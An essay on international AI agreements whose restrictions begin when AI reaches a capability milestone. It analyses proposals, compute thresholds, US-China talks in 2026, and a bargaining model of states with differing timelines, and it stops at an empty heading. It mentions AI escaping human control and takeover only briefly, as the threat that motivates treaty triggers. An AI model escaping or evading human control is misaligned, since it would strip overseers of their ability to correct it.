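# Milestone-triggered international AI agreements as bets between states with different timelines

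## What a milestone-triggered agreement is

In a milestone-triggered agreement, states accept restrictions that begin only when an agreed indicator crosses an agreed threshold. Parties to such an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could build what they like when they sign, but would have to stop or slow down once AI reached a stated level. These agreements appeal partly because governments face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the population exposed to serious harm. The agreements also appeal because states can accept the same text while disagreeing about when the milestone will arrive. A state that expects it within two years can sign because it thinks the restrictions will start soon, and a state that expects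 it in thirty can sign because it thinks they will not, which makes the agreement partly a bet on the date.

A clause of this kind might read:

> If the joint testing body finds that any AI model succeeds at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled engineer eight hours, no party may permit a training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP on its territory. Any party may withdraw on four months' notice.

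The wording is only an illustration, and some of its terms need defining. An AI model is a computer program, and most current models have learned from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The number 10²⁷ is a one followed by twenty-seven zeros. For scale, the European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class when their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

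### The five parts of the clause

The *indicator* is the quantity or finding that the parties watch. In the sample clause, it is the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Drafters could also use training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onward and found that most define their thresholds in training compute, because models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, though this correlation could weaken. A capability test measures more directly what a model can do, but Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard such testing as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change a score considerably.

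The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the restrictions begin, here eight hours at 80 percent. When the indicator crosses it, the trigger "fires".

Somebody then has to rule that this has happened, and that ruling is the *determination*. The agreement has to provide for it separately because a test result always depends on choices, such as which tasks to use, how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and whether 79 percent is close enough. The sample clause gives these choices to a joint body; if it named nobody, each party would rule for itself.

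The *restriction* is what the parties must do once the milestone is reached. It can apply to something other than the quantity they monitor. In the sample clause, for example, they monitor a test score but limit compute.

The last part is the *exit*, the terms on which a party may leave or the whole arrangement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. They mainly regulate how a single state leaves. If a treaty has no withdrawal terms, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The four months in the sample clause is the notice period Finke proposes for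 a cap on training compute. He reasons that signatories need time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building a frontier data centre, and the fastest such build so far took about four months. That is rather short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements for which other researchers had collected notice periods.

Company promises can be broken down in much the same way. The codebook of *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, covers statements of the form "if X, we will Y" and has separate categories for trigger and threshold, method, third-party involvement, and the action that a result requires. It has no category for exit, probably because a company can leave its own commitment by rewriting it. A state that has promised something to another state needs a way out that the other side accepted beforehand.

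### How far apart the forecasts are

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Published timelines differ by decades. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. By their definition, an automated coder exists when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the same group shortened its timelines slightly and explained that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That assumption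 suits a milestone-triggered agreement, because the agreement doesn't slow progress until it is triggered.

The other end of the range comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

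These forecasts are of different events, and one person could consistently hold both, so the gap of about twenty years between them overstates the disagreement. An automated coder has to replace programmers at one kind of company. AGI, as the panel defined it, has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

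The June survey allows a fairer comparison because it asked several groups to forecast the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would first achieve 80 percent success on software tasks of eight hours or more, which is the threshold in the sample clause. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. While the survey was still open, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Kokotajlo estimated that time horizons double about every four months. At that pace, three hours becomes eight in under six months, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected this trigger to fire around the end of 2026. The trend may break, but the gap between these forecasts shows that people with access to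 the same data can disagree by years about when a trigger will fire.

The two sides also see a change in the threshold very differently. Raising it from eight hours to eighty adds a little over three doublings, so a state that expects the trend to continue would expect the restrictions to start about thirteen months later. A state that expects the trend to flatten might expect them never to start.

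The terms "early-expecting state", for one that thinks the trigger will fire soon, and "late-expecting state", for one that thinks it will fire late or never, simplify by treating each government as if it had a single forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, gives an automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 20 percent chance of arriving after January 2035. A government's ministries, armed forces and companies also disagree with one another.

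### If-then commitments and the safety buffer

The idea grew out of proposals for regulating companies. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted rules that would be ready for sudden breakthroughs and politically feasible while people disagree about timelines. They proposed "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced fast and would relax if it slowed. Until regulation was complete, they wanted the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* later applied this approach to states.

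Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes this kind of commitment in detail. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and delays deployment or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls this an "appealing compromise" between people who expect the capability imminently and people who expect it very late or never, since the first group can expect important safeguards soon, while the second can expect the commitment to require little more than running tests.

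In this original form of the bet, the late camp still pays for the tests, and in an agreement between states it would also have to let foreigners check them. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, because no test can fully rule out that a model has the capability. The compromise may therefore lose support in the early camp, which it is supposed to give something to. Karnofsky also has a personal stake in the idea. He helped develop it in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had adopted frameworks of this type.

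In his main example, the capability that triggers the commitment, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He specifies in his notes that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model has this capability, the developer may offer it to users only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even keep the model.

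The ideal experiment to test whether a model has reached the tripwire would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can have participants attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick. Answering questions is strictly easier than coaching a novice through making a weapon, so a model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it.

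That asymmetry is the reason for a safety buffer, which starts the "then" part when tests suggest the capability is close, before it is clearly present. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the company tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. If the dangerous capability appears at an effective compute of C, the test is meant to give a warning from C/6 upward. In the worst case, a model just below C/6 triggers no warning and the next test comes at four times that compute, just below two thirds of C, which is still in time. The scheme relies on capability rising fairly predictably with compute, and on the designers having some idea of where C lies.

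Bengio and colleagues point out that better tests would permit a smaller buffer, but events in 2025 suggest that the tests were not yet good enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards that year after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If states used the same kind of buffer in an agreement, it would trigger when tests could not rule out a capability. The trigger would therefore come earlier, and the state that expects the milestone later would bear more of the risk of a false alarm.

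### Limits that work differently

A limit that applies at once is different from a milestone trigger, though both often include a number. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold", an amount of computing power beyond which states agree not to develop AI systems. Crossing that threshold breaks the treaty, whereas crossing the threshold in a milestone-triggered agreement starts the parties' duties. The difference shrinks if the cap is far above what developers can afford, because it then also constrains nobody for some years. Introducing limits in stages is not a trigger either. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) moves from transparency and confidence-building to a full agreement, but its limits do not depend on AI reaching a milestone.

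If a limit starts on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2030, states know when the restrictions will begin but not how capable AI will be by then. A state that expects dangerous systems in 2028 will think the date is too late, while one that expects them in 2050 will think it is twenty years too early. Their different forecasts make it hard to agree on a date, whereas both might sign an agreement triggered by a milestone.

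A relaxation condition loosens restrictions that are already in force, whereas a trigger starts them. Finke, who uses the term for any condition that raises a cap on training compute, notes that such conditions tend to be either accurate or easy to verify, but not both, because progress in safety is hard to establish unambiguously. The 2025 draft on superintelligence suggests lifting its restrictions after, among other things, a years-long record of success in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An agreement could contain both a trigger and a relaxation condition. If the parties cannot agree whether a trigger has been met, the restrictions never begin, while the same disagreement over a relaxation condition leaves them in place.

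## The agreements proposed for AI and what governments have accepted

Most AI treaties that researchers have drafted would restrict developers as soon as the treaties entered into force. Two proposals would restrict them only after a milestone was reached: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and a convention that the philosopher William MacAskill outlined in January 2026. Both depend above all on the United States and China, which have so far agreed to little more than talking about AI and warning each other of serious incidents.

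### Two proposals that wait for a milestone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Signatories would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The nonprofit offered this as an alternative to pausing all development at once, which many people reject because the missing pieces of AGI may take a long time to find. (Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, had likened the debate about existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.) But the nonprofit wanted the rules in place early, because a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might lead to AGI within a few months of training. It judged all AI of the time to be far below the treaty's threshold. People who expected AGI late could therefore accept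 the treaty without giving up any existing AI, and no other proposal discussed here appeals so directly to differing timelines.

A laboratory beyond the line could keep building general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002 percent a year, a figure the nonprofit took from nuclear reactors. Nobody yet has a method for showing that. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has stated that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A state that signed should probably expect the halt to cover nearly all frontier training, despite the exemption.

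The 2025 version is more detailed and more demanding. Scholefield and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set a training-compute threshold. A developer training a model above it would have to let the institutes test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The compute threshold only determines which models are tested, and an unfavourable finding triggers the pause. The pause is narrower than in the 2024 version because it applies only to that model and not to the developer's other work.

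Some of the duties would apply before any finding was made. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used, and inspectors could visit data centres. A state that expects the milestones to come late would therefore take on these obligations from the start. Timelines also matter less to the argument than they did in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how imminent loss of control is, but they recommend the design because some measures are ready now and the rest can adapt as research advances.

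The trigger in MacAskill's proposal is the start of what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and to host a convention. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds and any other urgent issues. Other countries could take part if they verifiably paused too, though MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions.

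A month's pause is a small sacrifice compared with an indefinite halt, but even a state that could forecast when the panel would rule could not know at signing what the convention would later require. Only the United States promises anything beforehand. China could wait until the panel ruled and then decide whether a seat at the convention was worth a month's pause. A Chinese government that expected no intelligence explosion would have no reason to oppose the plan or to sign anything.

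MacAskill expects support for his plan to come from forecasts converging, because the signs will be harder to miss as the threshold approaches. He does not argue that disagreement about timelines makes the plan acceptable, but a reader who commented on it noticed that states could treat the treaty as a bet. The reader argued that most world leaders do not believe an intelligence explosion is inevitable, so many would see such a treaty as a waste of time, while some might make larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them. The reader also worried that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding.

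*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a related scheme for frontier AI developers. Scholefield and colleagues include it in their review. Under the scheme, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether work on a model may continue. Governments could use the same mechanism, but they would first have to bind their own companies to it.

### Compute limits leave little to bet on

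The other drafts mostly set low limits on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have states regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Both rules would apply from entry into force, which requires only two ratifications. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

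These thresholds are lower than those in domestic law. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the level at which this treaty bans training, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports only above 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found that most international proposals also set lower thresholds than domestic law. For example, a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

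Developers have already passed several of these thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. If states set a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP today, the restrictions would apply immediately to both early-expecting and late-expecting states, and there would be no future event for them to disagree about. The late-expecting states would see only the drawbacks.

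Miotti and Wasil argue from urgency and make no use of differing timelines. In 2023 they cited predictions that AI might help people make biological weapons within two to three years and might escape control in as little as a few years. One paragraph of their treaty works somewhat like a milestone, though they do not present it that way. It bans AGI and superintelligence outright, regardless of the compute used. The ban would constrain a state little until somebody came close to building such a system, so a government that thinks AGI is fifty years away could easily accept it on its own. But the same article contains the compute cap, so the government would have to accept both or ask the other parties to separate them.

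Two other designs postpone development or detailed negotiation without setting a date. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate controls existed, but they define the threshold in words rather than numbers. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and negotiate detailed protocols later. This lets states sign while they are unsure about the science. A protocol could contain a milestone trigger, but each state would remain free to reject that protocol.

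The table compares the four proposals detailed enough to break down. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft in the last column.

| Part | Scholefield and colleagues | MacAskill | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute, then tests of the model | Benchmarks, investment, economic data | Training compute | Training compute |
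| Threshold | The institutes choose the compute level and judge what risk is unacceptable | Start of the intelligence explosion | 10²¹ FLOP for regulation, 10²⁴ for the ban | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for the ban |
| Determination | AI safety institutes | Expert panel | No ruling needed to start; yearly review of the numbers | No ruling needed to start; coalition authorities approve runs between the two thresholds |
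| Restriction | Pause on the model in question | One-month pause and a convention | Ban from entry into force | Ban, plus limits on AI research |
| Exit | No withdrawal terms | Pause ends after a month unless the convention needs longer | Six months' notice, if a state's supreme interests are at stake | Ends when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

### The argument for stopping now

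Scher and colleagues give the fullest case against waiting. Besides the compute limits, their draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. States would also have to restrict research that makes general AI more capable.

They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict at what scale of training dangerous capabilities will appear, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. The same uncertainty undermines a milestone trigger, because an indicator may not reach its threshold until after the danger has arrived.

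The remedy would also be harder by then. Once a developer has trained a dangerous system, people can do harm by running it, so limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control inference, the running of finished models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require far more invasive measures. If the system could also do much of the work of AI research, it could speed up the search for more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware.

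Verification also gets harder with every year of delay. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see the military value of superintelligence may build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist on a large scale yet. The compute needed to reach a given capability has also been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft agreement requires no monitoring below that level. Consumer computers might eventually be enough. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

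They acknowledge that with a halt, the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and believe leaders who understood the risk would act. They say that as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

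MacAskill concedes that making substantive rules now is the most compelling alternative to his plan, but he would still wait, mainly because a pause would be more useful later. Nearer the threshold, the signs of an intelligence explosion would be clearer, so more people would support preparing for it, including political leaders in different countries. Negotiators would have a better idea of what was likely to happen, and more capable AI to help them deliberate. Declaring a starting point would also turn a gradual acceleration into an event, which politicians can respond to more easily.

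He thinks a one-month pause is feasible as long as the United States leads its rivals by well over a month. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In September 2026, President Donald Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On either figure, the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead. The MIRI draft has to bind everyone because the United States would lose its lead if it stopped alone for years or decades.

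The two sides disagree most about whether there will be enough time between clear signs and real danger. MacAskill wants a threshold that comes before AI takeover is a serious risk and before one country has far more power than the rest, but late enough that ordinary politicians can see what is coming. He expects the acceleration to take months or a few years. If it took days or weeks, his convention would meet too late, though he suggests states could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the threshold was crossed.

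Scher and colleagues have the stronger case on prediction because capability testing is still immature. MacAskill's threshold avoids part of the problem because his panel would look for acceleration, which may be easier to detect than danger. But the panel could detect acceleration clearly and still not know how close the danger was.

The case for stopping now is weaker politically because, unlike a milestone-triggered agreement, it requires states that expect the milestone to come late to change their minds before they sign. A milestone-triggered agreement could also partly answer the objection about verification if states began registering chips at signing and postponed only the limits on training. States that expect a late milestone would then take on more obligations at the start, so the bet would be less attractive to them. The amount of early monitoring they would tolerate probably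 matters more in a negotiation than the exact threshold, but none of these proposals estimates it.

### What the United States and China have accepted

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue about AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said it would meet by November. In the Chinese account, which Stan (2026) covered in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

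US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described plans for exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release and on preserving human control, and for a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

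This channel is the closest the two governments have come to an if-then arrangement on AI. If a serious incident involves one side's models, that side warns the other. But neither government has publicly defined "serious", each would apparently judge its own incidents, and a warning would not oblige anyone to stop anything. A government gives up almost nothing by accepting this arrangement if it expects few incidents, or if it expects many but intends to decide for itself which ones count.

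The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he said American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both armed forces observe it, it limits how they use AI and leaves developers free to make the systems more capable.

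Trump has repeatedly rejected slowing down AI development. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Taken literally, that opposition rules out a milestone-triggered treaty, however distant the milestone. Yet on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement may mean that his position is softening, or "joint guardrails" may be a grander name for the planned dialogue.

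China's public language is more favourable to cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report mentions no offer to slow development, and a government can endorse human control while building as fast as it can. Three days before the meeting, Washington issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The United States is therefore already trying to slow China's development through trade policy, without promising to slow its own.

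Washington and Beijing have announced no restriction on AI that begins at a milestone. The multilateral agreements that Scholefield and colleagues listed in 2025 do not appear to contain one either. Many consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but nothing in Scholefield and colleagues' description suggests that its duties begin only when AI reaches some level. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The closest thing to a red line that Washington and Beijing have announced is their understanding on military decisions, which exists only as one official's account of a conversation.

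By early December, neither government appeared to have reported holding a first session of the AI dialogue or opening the incident channel. Military contacts were further along. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and a working group on unsafe encounters between the two armed forces met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because US officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year.

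## How opposite forecasts can make one agreement acceptable to both sides

States that disagree about when a milestone will arrive also disagree about what an agreement triggered by it is worth. Their disagreement can make possible a deal that would otherwise fail, but it can also prevent one that would have benefited both. The outcome depends mainly on which state would lose from the restrictions and what it gets for signing. The following model uses invented numbers and is only an illustration.

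Suppose two states are considering an agreement. If the restrictions come into force, the early-expecting state gains B, perhaps because it fears the other state's AI projects more than it values its own. The late-expecting state loses C. Both are net figures that include what each state gains from the other's restraint and what it gives up through its own. The early-expecting state puts the probability that the trigger will fire at p_E, and the late-expecting state puts it at p_L. At signing, the early-expecting state gives the late-expecting state something worth s, such as money, tariff relief, access to chips or a concession in an unrelated dispute.

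On average, the early-expecting state expects to gain p_E·B, so it will pay up to that much. The late-expecting state expects to lose p_L·C, so it wants at least that much. Both sign if

> p_L·C ≤ s ≤ p_E·B

A suitable payment exists whenever p_L/p_E is no larger than B/C. This result rests on the assumptions that each state cares only about its average outcome, sticks to its forecast after hearing the other side's, and keeps its word. The last two assumptions are strong, since one side may have evidence the other lacks, and the losing side may not comply once the trigger fires.

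### Pure bets and joint gains

In the first case, B is 60 and C is 100, so the restrictions would cost the late-expecting state more than they would benefit the early-expecting state. The early-expecting state puts the probability at 0.6 and the late-expecting state puts it at 0.1. The first would therefore pay up to 36 and the second would accept as little as 10, so both would agree to any payment from 10 to 36. At a payment of 20, the early-expecting state expects to gain 16 and the late-expecting state expects to gain 10.

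The two states cannot both be right. If the trigger fires, they are together 40 worse off, and if it never fires, the early-expecting state has transferred 20 to the late-expecting state. If they had agreed on any probability p above zero, the late-expecting state would have wanted at least 100p and the early-expecting state would have offered at most 60p, so no deal would have been possible. The agreement is therefore a pure bet that exists only because the forecasts differ.

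In the second case the values are reversed: B is 100 and C is 60. The restrictions produce a joint gain of 40 if they apply. If both states put the probability at 0.3, any payment from 18 to 30 works, and some payment works at any other shared probability above zero. If their forecasts differ as in the first case, the range widens to 6–60. Different timelines make this deal easier to reach but aren't necessary for it.

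The third case keeps those values and swaps the forecasts. The state that would gain now gives the trigger a probability of 0.1, so it offers at most 10. The state that would lose gives it a probability of 0.6, so it wants at least 36. They fail to agree, even though the restrictions would benefit them jointly and they would have reached a deal if they had shared any forecast.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Gaining state's probability | Losing state's probability | Highest offer | Lowest acceptable payment | Deal |
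|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 36 | 10 | Yes |
| Second, with a shared forecast | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 18 | Yes |
| Third | 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 36 | No |

With a payment at signing, disagreement helps only when the state that would lose from the restrictions expects them later than the other state does. The opposite may well be true of real governments. The country with the most advanced AI probably has the most to lose from a halt, and its officials can see the newest models first, which may lead them to expect the milestone sooner. A country that is behind would like its rival to stop, but it will offer little for the promise if it doubts that the milestone is near.

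Another weakness of a pure bet is that states must sign it while their forecasts still differ. The convergence of forecasts that MacAskill counts on would help an agreement with a joint gain but would remove any reason to sign a pure bet.

Pure bets may still have value, because B and C cover only the two signatories. In the first case, the world as a whole would gain from the restrictions coming into force if they also spared other countries a harm worth more than 40. Those countries might have no other way to get the two states to accept restraint. They could also contribute to the payment, which would turn the bet into a deal with a joint gain among everyone who paid for it.

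### Paying when the trigger fires

The timing of the payment also matters. If the gaining state promises to pay an amount t only if the trigger fires, then when it fires that state gains B − t and the other gains t − C. With the values of the third case, a payment of 80 leaves each state 20 better off if the restrictions apply and no worse off if they never do. Both can therefore sign, whatever probability each assigns to the trigger.

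So moving the payment can make the deal that failed in the third case acceptable to both states. The same change makes the pure bet in the first case impossible, because no single amount is both below 60 and above 100. That bet works only if one state hands over something now in exchange for a promise that the other thinks it will probably never have to keep.

If payment is due when the milestone is reached, the state that expected it later must trust its rival to pay just as it gives up its own AI projects. Payment at signing shifts the risk to the rival, which must then trust that state to give up its projects after it already has the money. Drafters could split the payment between the two dates, but each part would still depend on one side's good faith.

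None of the milestone proposals described so far includes a substantial payment. If s is zero, a state that expects to lose from the restrictions will sign only if it considers the trigger practically impossible or gets some other benefit from signing, such as a better reputation. A state that gains on balance from mutual restraint isn't really betting and needs no payment.

Duties that begin at signing, such as admitting inspectors to data centres, also reduce the room for a deal. Suppose the state that expects the milestone later in the first case puts this burden at 10. The lowest payment it will accept then rises from 10 to 20. If the burden reaches 26, only one payment is acceptable to both states, and above 26 no payment is.

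### Costs that lie far in the future

States may agree that a trigger will fire eventually but disagree about when. Discounting, the practice of counting a future cost or benefit for less than a present one, can then make a deal possible, as different probabilities did before. Suppose the trigger will bring one state a benefit of 60 and impose a cost of 100 on the other, and both discount at 5 percent a year. If the first state expects the trigger in two years, the benefit is worth about 54 to it today. If the second expects it in thirty years, the cost counts as about 23. They could therefore agree on any payment between 23 and 54 from the first state to the second, even though both are certain that the trigger will fire. If both expected it in two years, the cost would count as about 91, which is more than the first state would pay, and there would be no deal.

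Smaller disagreements about timing may not be enough. Counting from the end of 2026, the median superforecaster and the median member of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the eight-hour milestone roughly two and eleven years away, respectively. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, the benefit of 60 is again worth 54 today to a state with the shorter forecast, but the cost of 100 is equivalent to 58 today for a state with the longer one, so two such states could not make the first case work through their different timelines alone.

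Two states with identical forecasts can still find a deal acceptable if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose both expect the trigger in twenty years. If the gaining state discounts at 2 percent a year, its gain of 60 is worth about 40 today. The losing state's loss of 100 counts as only about 15 today if it discounts at 10 percent. Governments near an election might discount still more steeply, because their successors would bear the loss.

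The calculation assumes that the cost of stopping stays the same while the parties wait. It could grow, because companies will have built more data centres and more of the economy may rely on new models. If the cost rose by 5 percent a year, it would exactly cancel a 5 percent discount rate, and a thirty-year delay would not reduce the present value of the cost. A state that expects the milestone to come late, and so treats the halt as a small concession, may be overlooking how much activity it would have to stop when the milestone arrives.

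### What research on contracts has found

Negotiation researchers call such deals contingent contracts. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months to homeowners who doubt it. They could agree on a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and a 5 percent penalty for finishing late. Each side expects the terms to favor it, so they can agree without settling who is right. The article also warns that the homeowners may be misinformed and end up overpaying.

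The bonus also gives the builder a reason to work faster, which is the usual explanation for paying people by results. *Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) instead treats such contracts as bets between people with different prior beliefs. In one example, an employer lets a worker choose between a fixed wage and a share of the profits. The choice separates optimistic workers from pessimistic ones, and an optimist may take the profit share because of a belief that the employer doesn't hold. This approach fits a milestone-triggered agreement better than the builder's bonus does, because the trigger is meant to start restrictions, not to reward either state for reaching the milestone.

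Negotiators often miss contingent agreements like these. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, argued that people find them when they treat the negotiation as a shared problem and look for ways to use their differences. They expected negotiators to do this less often when concern for the relationship was out of balance with the pressure to account for their decisions. In their first experiment, they varied both factors in a negotiation where both sides could gain, and recorded whether participants reached a contingent agreement. The second experiment tested the idea with a written scenario, and both experiments supported it.

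Diplomats from rival powers might be a clear example of that imbalance, since they answer closely to their capitals and may care little about the relationship. If the finding applies to them, they could miss a bet that both sides would accept, even when their forecasts fit the first case. But governments have months to prepare and can employ people to look for such deals, so the problem may be smaller for them than in laboratory negotiations.

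#### How a chance to bet can displace a settlement

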